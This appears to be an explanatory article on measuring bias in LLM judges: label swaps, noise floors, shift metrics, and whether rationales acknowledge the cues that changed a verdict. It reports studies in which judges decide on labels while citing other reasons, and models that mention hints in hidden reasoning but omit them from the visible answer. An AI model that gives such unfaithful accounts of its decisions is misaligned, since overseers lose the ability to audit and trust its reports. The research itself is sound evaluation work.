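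A human majority can reveal an experimenter's own prejudices. Soumik checked a similar case by asking two people to compare 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one with markdown formatting and one without. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Without the human figure, someone could have defended the judges by saying formatting makes text easier to read.

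But people can be wrong too, and flattery is the feature on which we should trust them least. Raters chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, but that doesn't make half the correct rate. If a developer wants a judge to ignore praise, the judge should score answers the same with or without it, even if most users enjoy being flattered. A judge that disagrees with the majority may be using a different, and possibly better, standard.

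### One result, several explanations

If an experiment avoids all of these problems and the judge still consistently scores the padded exercise answer higher, its scores are sensitive to padding. The judge may lack the relevant concept, fail to detect the padding, detect it but fail to apply the value, or apply a different standard. Any of these would produce this result. An average difference of zero is no easier to interpret, because the judge may never have noticed the padding, or it may have penalized the repetition and rewarded the extra warmth by the same amount on average.

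To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs another measurement on the same answers. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a user asks for the name of a park shown in a photograph. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, and the other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model the user's question directly, it replied that the image did not show the name. The judge evidently could have known that the answer it preferred was false, although it may not have checked the photograph while comparing the two.

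## Changing labels while the answer stays the same

Changing only the label beside an answer avoids the unintended changes that rewriting introduces. The experimenter can put "written by a cardiologist" beside the padded exercise answer and "author unknown" beside the short one, have the judge compare them, then swap the labels and repeat the comparison. The text and order of the answers stay the same, so any change in the verdict must come from the labels or from chance. This method doesn't need RATE's assumption that unintended changes cancel out on average.

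The change to the prompt can be very small. In one run from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro evaluated 20 story-writing constraints that another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had selected. The prompt falsely called the list Gemini's "own selection" and otherwise matched the unlabelled version.

The method works only for features that an experimenter can change without changing the text, such as the author, the date or the answer's popularity. Labeling the padded exercise answer "concise version" would test whether the judge relies on labels, but would reveal little about whether it detects padding.

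Label experiments can still narrow down the explanations for a wrong score. If a judge reliably picks the better answer without labels and the worse one with them, it can evidently tell the two apart, so a missing concept is unlikely. But the label may have made the judge read less closely and miss a flaw, which would be a missed detection. Or the judge may have registered the flaw but given the label more weight, which would be a failure to apply. Distinguishing these explanations requires other evidence, such as changes in the judge's internal activations.

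### Gross shift, net shift and noise

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in which one answer has the label "expert" and the other "unknown", and then compares them again with the labels swapped. In 72 pairs it picks the same answer both times. In 20 it picks whichever answer has the expert label, and in 8 it picks whichever answer does not. With a verdicts moving toward the label, b moving away and n pairs in total,

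Gross shift = (a + b)/n = 28%

Net shift = (a − b)/n = 12 points

Now suppose the experimenter also runs the 100 pairs twice with the labels in the same place, and 10 verdicts change. The noise floor is then 10%, and some of the 28 changes would have happened without the swap. Subtracting 10 from 28 leaves 18. The net shift doesn't need this correction, because about five of the chance changes should favor the expert and about five should go the other way, so they cancel out.

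If the labels made no difference, 28 changes would still split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8 about 4% of the time by chance. The 95% interval for the net shift runs from roughly 2 to 22 points, so 100 pairs are enough to suggest a preference for experts but not to measure its size precisely.

Labels can also affect individual verdicts without producing a net shift. If 14 verdicts moved each way, the judge would have no overall preference, but the 28 changes would exceed the noise floor of 10. The judge might, for example, favor experts on medicine and mark them down on cooking.

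Studies sometimes use one name for both quantities. *The Silent Judge* (2025) defines its verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, a gross measure, but reports signed results. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures the net shift, which is the difference between how often the judge picks the first answer under one label order and how often it does so under the other. In both studies, judges favored answers labeled 2025 over answers labeled 1950. *The Silent Judge* reports a shift of 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 points for a Gemini model on LitBench, a collection of creative writing. The 4-point shift means little without a noise floor and an interval. *The Judge Who Never Admits* reports a shift of 30 points for GPT-4o on ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations, and the rationales never mentioned the date. It also found that judges consistently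 favored answers attributed to experts, followed by humans, language models and unknown authors.

### CALM

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, assembled an earlier catalogue of 12 tests, called CALM. Some of the tests rewrite an answer, for instance to pad it or make its tone angry. Others keep the answer's wording and replace "Assistant A" with the name of a model, add a statement that most people prefer one answer, mention an assistant's favorite food, or give an assistant an identity such as refugee.

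In most tests, the judge compared each original pair twice and the altered pair once. Ye and colleagues define the robustness rate (RR) as the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration, and the consistency rate (CR) as the share that stay the same when the judge compares the original pair again. The gross shift is therefore 1 − RR, and the noise floor is 1 − CR.

RR can mislead unless it is compared with how often the judge repeats its verdicts when nothing changes. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when model names replaced the anonymous labels and 85.6% when nothing changed, so the names had no visible effect. Claude 3.5 kept 61.0% of its verdicts when the prompt claimed that a majority favored one answer, compared with 91.5% on a rerun. The claim seems to have changed about 30 more verdicts per 100 than rerunning did, but this difference is approximate because the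 majority test used 150 questions and the rerun used 439.

### Counting only verdicts that were correct before

Neither rate requires knowing which answer is better. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this "label-free self-consistency" cannot separate bias from ordinary error. Their "label" means the correct verdict, not a label beside the answer. A judge that always picks the worse answer has a perfect robustness rate. The robustness rate also falls by the same amount whether a label beside the answer moves the judge from the worse answer to the better one or the other way round.

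Zhou and colleagues use "judgment error" for a misjudgment of quality that comes from limited knowledge or reasoning, and "judgment bias" for a systematic response to something irrelevant. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs that people have ranked and counts only the verdicts that were correct before the change:

Bias sensitivity rate = (verdicts correct before and wrong after) / (verdicts correct before)

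When the prompt claimed a majority for the worse answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed 43.6% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19.5% and o4-mini 8.8%.

This is a better test of whether a judge can recognize quality and still score against it, but a judge can also pick the better of two answers by luck. A judge that chooses at random gets half the pairs right, then gets half of those wrong the second time, so its bias sensitivity rate is 50% even though the change doesn't affect its choices. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging, picked the better answer only 53.4% of the time before any change, so its rate of 31.6% is weak evidence about bias.

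Noise inflates the rate for better judges too, because a verdict that starts out correct can only get worse. Zhou and colleagues also report changes in both directions, pooled over all the tests that apply to each judge. In 4,504 comparisons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from correct to wrong 384 times and from wrong to correct 291 times. These changes affected 15% of the comparisons but lowered its accuracy by only 2 points, although its overall bias sensitivity rate was 10.2%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, so about 90% of the changes were harmful. Claude's 291 improvements may include both real effects of the rewritten answers and noise, which only rerunning the judge on unchanged answers could separate.

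A stricter design would keep only the pairs that the judge gets right in all five of five unlabelled runs. A judge guessing at random would do this on about 3% of pairs. If adding a label then reversed the verdicts on the pairs that were kept, luck would be a poor explanation.

### Typed decision models

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of CALM's tests and three of their own on typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass, without writing any text. They tested eight of these models in October 2026, alongside two generative judges from 2024 and five from 2026.

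They subtracted the noise floor from the gross shift to get the excess, E = CR − RR. They reported a bias only when the whole 95% interval for E was above 5 points. The excess can slightly understate the effect of a label, because a verdict reversed by both the label and chance returns to its original value. If the label reverses a share q of verdicts and chance independently reverses a share r, then E = q(1 − 2r). In the expert example, an excess of 18 points and a noise floor of 10% would mean that the label reversed about 22.5 verdicts in 100.

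All eight typed decision models were biased, in three to eight of the twelve tests. Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was sad, angry, fearful or cheerful, the accuracy of a typical model fell from 99% to 42%, though the rewriting may have made those answers less clear as well. All eight were also biased by the order of the answers, which hardly affected the generative judges of 2026. Results for cues outside the text varied a lot:

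| Judge | Claimed majority | Famous model name | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Tev1 4B | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| Clef | 27 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

*Changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance, from Lukassen and colleagues. The last two judges are generative.*

Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, yet a claimed majority changed over four times as many of their verdicts as of Qwen3.8-27B's. Lukassen and colleagues cannot say whether the cause is the extra training, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way of reading out the verdict. By RR alone, the typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 generative judge in eight of eleven tests. After subtracting noise, it was more robust in only three, because typed decision models hardly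 ever change a verdict on a rerun and so have little noise to subtract.

The placement of a cue also matters. Typed decision models tended to reject answers with an invented citation. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better answer. An experimenter who put citations only on worse answers would have mistaken this tendency for good judgment.

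Labels can shift the models' probabilities without changing their verdicts. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. When the cue was a claimed majority, the typical model also kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. A benchmark that records only winners would not register those shifts, but they would affect what a model learns if the probability is used as its training reward.

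### Five conditions for one pair of summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) swapped labels and also compared the judges' rationales. In their main experiment, a language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so neither should clearly win. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The researchers then labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as coming from a traditional system that extracts sentences from the source.

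| Condition | What the judge sees | What the contrast isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No labels | The reference for the other conditions |
| True label | The original source labels | Against blind: the effect of adding these labels |
| Flipped label | The same labels, exchanged | Against true label: the effect of which summary has which label |
| Placebo badge | A credible badge that carries no information | Against blind: the effect of an empty badge |
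| Late correction | Flipped labels, then the true ones after a verdict | Against the first verdict: whether the judge revises it |

Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if changing the labels, with the texts fixed, changes neither how often it gives each verdict nor the measurable properties of its rationales. If X is the texts, C the labels, r the verdict, e the rationale and φ(e) some property of the rationale, the condition is

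Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

They treat this as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that answered "tie" to everything, always with the same sentence, would satisfy both equations.

The judges were five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a prompt that asked directly for a verdict and a short explanation, they never declared a tie in these four conditions:

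| Judge | Blind | True label | Flipped label | Placebo badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

*Verdicts for candidate 1 in 1,000 comparisons, from Tapwal and colleagues. Their other figures for Gemma imply a blind count of 491.*

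Adding the original labels, which attributed candidate 1 to a language model, moved between 29 and about 50 verdicts in 100 toward candidate 1. Tapwal and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the label, but most of the movement seems to come from the presence of labels and not from their content. If the judges had followed the label, flipping it should have sent most verdicts to candidate 2, which did not happen with any judge. The net shift between the two label orders was 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the others. Labels may have strengthened a preference for one position, although the researchers say they randomized the order of the summaries. The paper is also inconsistent about which candidate the flipped label favors, so there may be an error in the tables. Judges that picked candidate 1 every time could still have had a preference for the label that was too small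 to change the counts.

Tapwal and colleagues summarize such shifts by subtracting the blind frequency of each outcome from its frequency with labels and keeping only the increases. If L is the increase for the candidate that the label favors, O the increase for the other candidate and T the increase in ties, their anchoring score is L/(L + O + T). The score measures only the direction of the shifts, so a judge that changed two verdicts in 1,000, both toward the label, would score 1, the maximum. L itself is more informative. When the researchers padded a summary or made its tone more confident, L was 0.04 to 0.11 with the direct prompt, compared with 0.29 to 0.51 for the original labels.

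They also measured how the judges behaved without labels. One measure is the share of equal pairs that a judge calls a tie. The other is |2p − 1|(1 − t), where t is the share of ties and p is candidate 1's share of the remaining verdicts. A perfectly neutral judge scores zero on the second. When both candidates were the same text with different labels, the judges declared ties in 976 to 987 of 1,000 comparisons. Labels apparently have little effect when the texts are visibly identical.

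The most verdicts changed after the late correction. Judges using the direct prompt changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after learning the true labels. The corrected labels probably did not cause this. Mistral had chosen candidate 1 in every comparison, whether the labels were flipped or true, so applying the correction would have left its verdicts unchanged. Instead, 76% of them changed. Judges may treat any follow-up message as a hint that their verdict was wrong. A control that repeated the same labels and asked for another verdict would show how often that happens.

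Tapwal and colleagues compared rationales only for pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. They turned each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured drift as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, where 0 means identical. The reported average drift from the blind rationale was about 0.75 to 0.81. If that figure is the average of this measure, the average cosine similarity was about −0.5 or lower, which is hardly plausible for two explanations of the same verdict. The figure may instead be the share of rationales that drifted past a threshold, which the paper also defines.

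The researchers also scored each rationale 1 if it was closer to a description of the label the condition favored, 0 if it was closer to the opposite label, and 0.5 if neither. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the others at most 0.10. These averages are all below the 0.5 midpoint, so they are weak evidence that the rationales shifted toward the favored label. The researchers caution that these measures depend on the choice of scorer, and they report no confidence intervals.

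### Fixing the notes before the score

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge commits to its evidence before it states a preference.

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and cites passages in support. It gives no verdict.
2. The notes are then final. The judge uses only these notes to score each criterion from 0 to 5.
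3. The judge combines the scores into a verdict, with a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

With this procedure, adding or flipping labels moved every outcome by only about a point or two. Late correction changed 5% to 22% of verdicts, far fewer than with the direct prompt. But the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of the blind comparisons, and about as often with labels. According to the human check, ties are the right verdict on these pairs, so the experiment does not show that judges using this procedure would still pick the better summary when one was clearly better.

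Ties alone do not explain the stability. Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that names the same four criteria but doesn't make the judge commit to notes first. With this prompt, 71% to 84% of blind comparisons were ties, but with the original labels only 8% to 22% were ties, and 66% to 92% of verdicts went to candidate 1. Committing to notes first therefore does seem to help. But the judge still sees the labels while it writes its notes, so they could influence which passages it cites. A developer who can remove the labels should do that. The remedy is more useful for cues that nobody can remove, such as padding. When the researchers padded a summary, committing to notes first kept the shift toward the padded version to 2 points or less.

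### A label can be evidence

Labels are often relevant, although everything so far assumes they aren't. A cardiologist is more likely than a stranger to be right about exercise and heart disease, and medical advice from 1950 may well be out of date. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) places its experiments in a long line of research on how people use a source's credibility to judge a message. An AI judge that also takes credibility into account may be reasoning well.

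Suppose experts give the better answer in 70% of pairs against unknown authors, so the label alone gives odds of 7 to 3 for the expert. If the label and the text are independent evidence, a careful judge multiplies their odds. When the text favors the unknown author by 2 to 1, the combined odds for that author are 2 × 3/7, or about 0.86, so the judge should narrowly choose the expert. When the text favors the unknown author by 4 to 1, the combined odds are about 1.7, so the judge should choose the unknown author. Swapping labels would therefore change this judge's verdict only on close pairs. Lukassen and colleagues found that cues mostly reverse hesitant verdicts, but a biased judge and a careful one would both show that pattern.

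The labels in *Faithful or Fabricated?* were informative too. When Tapwal and colleagues compared real extractive summaries with ones from a language model, the judges chose the language model's summary in at least 970 of every 1,000 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the language model's summaries being better, so a judge has good reason to expect less of a summary labeled as extractive. Similarly, a judge that rejects an answer with an invented citation may have noticed that the citation is implausible. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle whether this explains the rejections.

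A grader may have to ignore even good evidence. CALM instructs the judge not to favor certain names, so a judge that favors them breaks its rubric even if the names predict quality. Without such an instruction, a judge that gives weight to the author is applying a different standard from one that scores the text alone. That standard makes much more sense for a reader deciding whom to believe than for a developer who wants to reward better text.

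Experimenters can reduce the problem by using labels that carry no information. The placebo badges in *Faithful or Fabricated?* do this imperfectly, because they look credible and the judge cannot detect that they are empty. Lukassen and colleagues used a plainer control, a note saying that one assistant identifies as a software engineer. For the typical typed decision model, this note changed 4 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while notes naming groups such as refugees or Black people changed 3. The group named in the note made no visible difference, though a single artificial sentence is a poor test of fairness.

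Another option is to tell the judge that a coin toss assigned the labels. The labels then carry no information about quality, so a judge that was using them as evidence should stop shifting its scores. But this statement also works as a warning, so a judge that was simply biased might stop too. It would help to add a third version of the prompt, telling the judge that someone has verified the labels. A judge that treats labels as evidence should shift its scores most when it believes the labels are verified and not at all when it believes they are random. If it shifts them equally in every version, it is not taking the labels' reliability into account.

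The remaining option is to use items whose quality the judge can check from the text. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) puts source labels on arguments and asks about fallacies, which don't depend on who published the argument. It reports that the labels biased people more than language models. *Whose Facts Win?* instead uses conflicting facts that are equally plausible, which isolates the influence of the source but leaves the model little else to go on.

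A judge that cannot follow a proof has some reason to trust a mathematician's name, just as a person would. The experimenter should therefore confirm that the judge repeatedly gets the item right without labels. For the exercise answers, a suitable item is a score for concision alone, because the judge can see both texts and the cardiologist's name is no evidence about how often an answer repeats itself. If the padded answer's concision score rises when the name appears, the change is hard to defend as sensible use of evidence.

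## Asking the judge to explain its verdict

If a judge gives the padded exercise answer a higher concision score when a cardiologist's name appears beside it, the judge has relied on the name. A generative judge usually writes a rationale too, so the experimenter can check whether it reports relying on the name. The experimenter swaps the labels, notes which verdicts change, and searches the rationales for the cue, which here is the name. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the cue.

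| Verdict when the labels swap | Rationale names the cue | Rationale omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The judge relied on the cue and probably reported it | The judge relied on the cue and gave other reasons |
| Stays the same | The judge registered the cue, but the cue did not decide the verdict | The cue had no visible effect, so there was nothing to report |

An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the cue had no influence, because a label can weaken a preference without reversing it.

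The test comes from research on question answering. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues steered models toward particular options, for instance by giving them worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models' step-by-step reasoning justified the resulting answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in the prompts of models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints only 39% of the time.

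### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Silent Judge* applied the test to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using labels for the source and date of each text. The judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench under each arrangement of labels. GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, and 42% when the dates were swapped. None of the judges' roughly 3,400 rationales mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

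Its larger successor, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on the same two datasets, again with 100 pairs per condition. It added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each label was a sentence after the two answers, saying, for example, that the second answer dated from 2025. The judge gave the number of the better answer, then a brief reason.

| Judge | Label | Material | Verdict shift, points | Acknowledgment rate |
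|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Creative writing | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative writing | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Creative writing | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Gender | Factual answers | 2 | 0% |

*Selected results from The Judge Who Never Admits. Positive shifts favor the labels 2025, educated, Black and male.*

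The results include all four combinations of whether a cue affected the judge's choices and whether the judge's rationales mentioned it. GPT-4o and Qwen3 were about equally sensitive to dates on factual answers, but only Qwen3's rationales mentioned them. Qwen3's rationales also often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which had almost no net effect on its choices. Gender had little effect on GPT-4o's choices and did not appear in its rationales.

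Judges acknowledged labels less often in creative writing, even though the labels affected them more. Across all judges and labels, the average size of the shift was about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories, while the acknowledgment rate fell from 10% to 2%. One possible explanation is that a recent date is a reasonable argument for a factual answer but a poor one for a story. If so, the acknowledgment rate partly measures which reasons a judge considers acceptable to give.

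The paper's table captions describe these figures as net shifts, although its text defines verdict shift as the share of verdicts that changed. If they are net shifts, Qwen3's −3 for ethnicity could be the result of many changes in opposite directions that mostly cancelled out. In that case, its frequent mentions of ethnicity may reflect a real influence on its verdicts.

These judges are now old, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All ten scored items higher when the prompt said the judge had selected them than when it said another language model had, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The judges justified each score in two or three sentences, so researchers could run the same check on those justifications.

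In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, 152 times for each of six filenames. Naming an AI model as the source in the filename typically moved the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, in a direction that depended on the judge. The effect also depended on the document, and for one text, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average scores under different filenames were up to 0.85 points apart. Popov told the judges to return only a number, so his experiment shows that current judges still respond to labels but not whether they would report this influence.

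### How many mentions to expect

The right acknowledgment rate for a judge depends on how often the label decides its verdict. A judge that ignores the labels has no influence to report, so its rationales should seldom mention them. Both studies of acknowledgment, however, describe a faithful judge as one with few verdict shifts and a high acknowledgment rate.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o should have mentioned the date. Its net shift of 30 points over 100 pairs means that in at least 30 pairs it picked whichever answer had the 2025 label. Without labels it would still have picked one of the two answers, so the date changed only one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs. If GPT-4o had named the date whenever the date changed its verdict, it would have done so in at least 30 of its 200 rationales, but it did so in none of them.

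Qwen3 mentioned the date in about 114 of its 200 rationales (57%), but this doesn't show that it was open about the verdicts that the date changed. Even if swapping the dates had changed its choice on every pair, the date would have decided only 100 verdicts, so at least 14 of the mentions must come from verdicts that the date did not decide. All of the mentions could even come from pairs on which Qwen3 chose the same answer both times.

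This arithmetic assumes that no verdicts changed by chance and that the labels affect verdicts only through what they state. Reporting acknowledgment separately for changed and unchanged pairs, along with a verdict on each pair without labels, would make the arithmetic unnecessary.

### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint that affected the answer doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. A model's computation involves many factors at once, and a short text can report only some of them, so an incomplete explanation may still reflect how the model reached its answer. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, not judging.

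Zaman and Srivastava gave hints to three small models, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, it failed to acknowledge the hint in its reasoning at least 80% of the time. They then tested whether this reasoning had contributed to the answer. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many of the settings they tried, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, which suggests that the reasoning had mattered there.

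Another test separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and c_h the reasoning it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted option, then

Direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

Indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, which means the reasoning itself made the hinted answer more likely, even though it never mentioned the hint.

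In one of their examples, a question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete, so it answers "closed". With a hint pointing to "open", it reasons that the path must be unobstructed, so it answers "open". The new reasoning is faithful in the sense that it leads to the new answer, but a reader couldn't tell from it that a hint was involved.

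The disagreement is partly about what faithfulness requires. Zaman and Srivastava consider an explanation faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer, even if it omits a factor. But someone auditing a judge usually wants to know which factors changed the verdict, so such an omission matters a great deal for an audit.

They also use repeated sampling to argue that the reasoning is merely incomplete. They generated 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations acknowledges the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16. They interpret the rise as evidence of incompleteness, and note that the chance hardly rises with less conspicuous hints, such as an answer hidden in metadata.

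This evidence is weaker than it looks, because different base rates could produce both curves. If a model independently acknowledged the hint in each explanation with probability q, the chance of at least one acknowledgment in k tries would be 1 − (1 − q)^k, which also rises with k. A q of about 13% is enough to reach 90% in 16 tries. Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% to 20% of single explanations, but on the largest set of questions it acknowledged the metadata in less than 1%. The sampling does show that one explanation is a poor guide to what a model might have written, which is a good reason to collect several from a judge.

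### Detecting an acknowledgment

All these rates depend on a method for deciding whether a text acknowledges the cue. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, as their detector, then checked it against their own reading of 100 explanations. They also tried GPT-4o on the same explanations. The percentages they report imply the following counts:

| Detector | Real acknowledgments found, of 16 | False alarms, of 84 | Precision | Accuracy |
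|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 | 9 | 36% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 1 | 80% | 87% |

Precision is the share of detected acknowledgments that are real. GPT-4o has much higher precision, but it still missed three quarters of the real acknowledgments. Accuracy is misleading here, because a detector that always answered "no acknowledgment" would score 84%. gpt-oss-20b flagged 14 explanations and the humans found 16, so its overall rate looks right, but most of those 14 were wrong. Its false detections nearly offset the acknowledgments it missed.

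*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three detectors on 10,276 reasoning texts and got acknowledgment rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, the choice of detector changed the rate by 30.6 points. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the gap between the highest and lowest rates came mainly from two kinds of hint. The detectors that produced those two rates differed by 43 points on hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people and by 33 points on hints about its earlier answers. A 10-point difference between two judges in separate studies therefore means little unless the studies used the same detector.

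*The Judge Who Never Admits* does not explain how it identified mentions, but poor detection is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's zero. If 30 rationales had named the date and the detector had a one in four chance of catching each, the chance of it missing all 30 would have been less than 1 in 5,000. A sentence about a date is also much easier to spot than a vague admission of influence. But this reasoning assumes that the detector works at all, so experimenters should plant a few obvious acknowledgments and check that it finds them.

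Detectors also disagree because a judge can mention a detail without admitting that it influenced the verdict. A judge might write, "Although the first answer is from 1950, it is more accurate," which names the date but denies that it decided the verdict. A keyword search would count this sentence as an acknowledgment, but Zaman and Srivastava told their detector to exclude such cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked 50 texts by hand and found that keyword matching flagged too many. It also cautions that an acknowledgment doesn't establish that the written reasoning caused the answer. Qwen3's rate of 46% counts every mention of ethnicity, whether it reports an influence, denies one or simply describes the prompt.

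### Prompts that discourage an honest answer

*The Judge Who Never Admits* prompts the judge to explain briefly why the chosen response is better and to consider correctness and clarity, so a rationale about clarity follows the instructions. If the two answers were nearly equal and the date decided the verdict, a one-sentence reason would still naturally describe the chosen answer's merits. In a fairer test, the experimenter would ask the judge to list everything that affected its verdict, including information outside the answers, and allow enough room for the list. This instruction might make the judge more careful about labels, so the experimenter would have to measure the verdict shift again under the new prompt.

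The judge in that study also writes its verdict, "1" or "2", before its reason, so the reason cannot have caused the verdict. Zaman and Srivastava's defense, that reasoning can transmit a hint's influence without naming it, therefore doesn't apply to these rationales. They may still be accurate reports, or they may be plausible reconstructions of why someone would prefer the chosen answer. To test how easily the judge produces such reconstructions, an experimenter could insert the opposite verdict and let the judge complete the reason. If it justifies the inserted verdict just as fluently, its ordinary rationales provide little evidence about how it decided.

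A judge can construct a reason for its verdict after the fact using only accurate facts. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 4 assessing loan applications that differed in the applicant's religion. The model never cited religion, but it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one case and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so the inconsistency shows only when the two are compared. Tapwal and colleagues also report that judges often rationalized their verdicts when the labels changed but the texts did not.

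A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may still not mention what influenced it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label the same 1,520 answers safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before its verdict. On 150 subtly harmful answers, it called 33.1% unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt said that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. A keyword search found no reference to these consequences in any of its reasoning.

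That exact zero is suspicious. The keyword list includes "production", "consequence" and "permanently", and a judge assessing thousands of answers about subjects such as dangerous chemicals would probably use at least one of them, so the search may have failed. Gupta and colleagues also say the zero covers 4,560 judgments, but the counts in their detailed results add up to 3,460. Their experiment is better evidence that the sentence about consequences shifted verdicts than that the judge never mentioned it.

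An experimenter could instead ask the judge, "Did the date affect your verdict?" This gives the judge a chance to admit the influence, but it also suggests that there was one. Models tend to agree with what a question suggests, so a yes may not be a report on how the judge decided. To check, the experimenter can ask the same question about pairs whose verdict stayed the same when the dates were swapped. If the judge says yes on 60% of the pairs whose verdict changed and 60% of those whose verdict didn't, its answers contain no information about the influence of dates, whereas rates of 60% and 10% would mean they contain some. Asking about a label that never appeared in the prompt would show how often the judge agrees with a plainly false suggestion.

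### Silence and knowledge

A cue such as a label changes the judge's internal activations and makes one verdict more likely, but the judge may leave the cue out of its rationale because it has no access to that process. It would then explain its choice much as an outsider would, by looking for good qualities in the chosen answer. Or the judge may have registered the cue in a form it could report and still left it out.

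The second case seems to occur. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 12 models that write separate reasoning before their visible answer. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to.

| Where keywords for the hint appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the reasoning and the visible answer | 32.4% |
| Only the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only the visible answer | 0.5% |
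| Neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, had such keywords in its reasoning in 93% of its 819 cases and in none of its visible answers. Young suggests that training may cause this, because a model rewarded only for its final answer may learn to keep suspicious material in its reasoning and out of the text that users see. Models were most open about hints from a professor, which they mentioned in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases, and less open about hints from leaked answers. This fits the idea that models mostly report reasons that sound acceptable.

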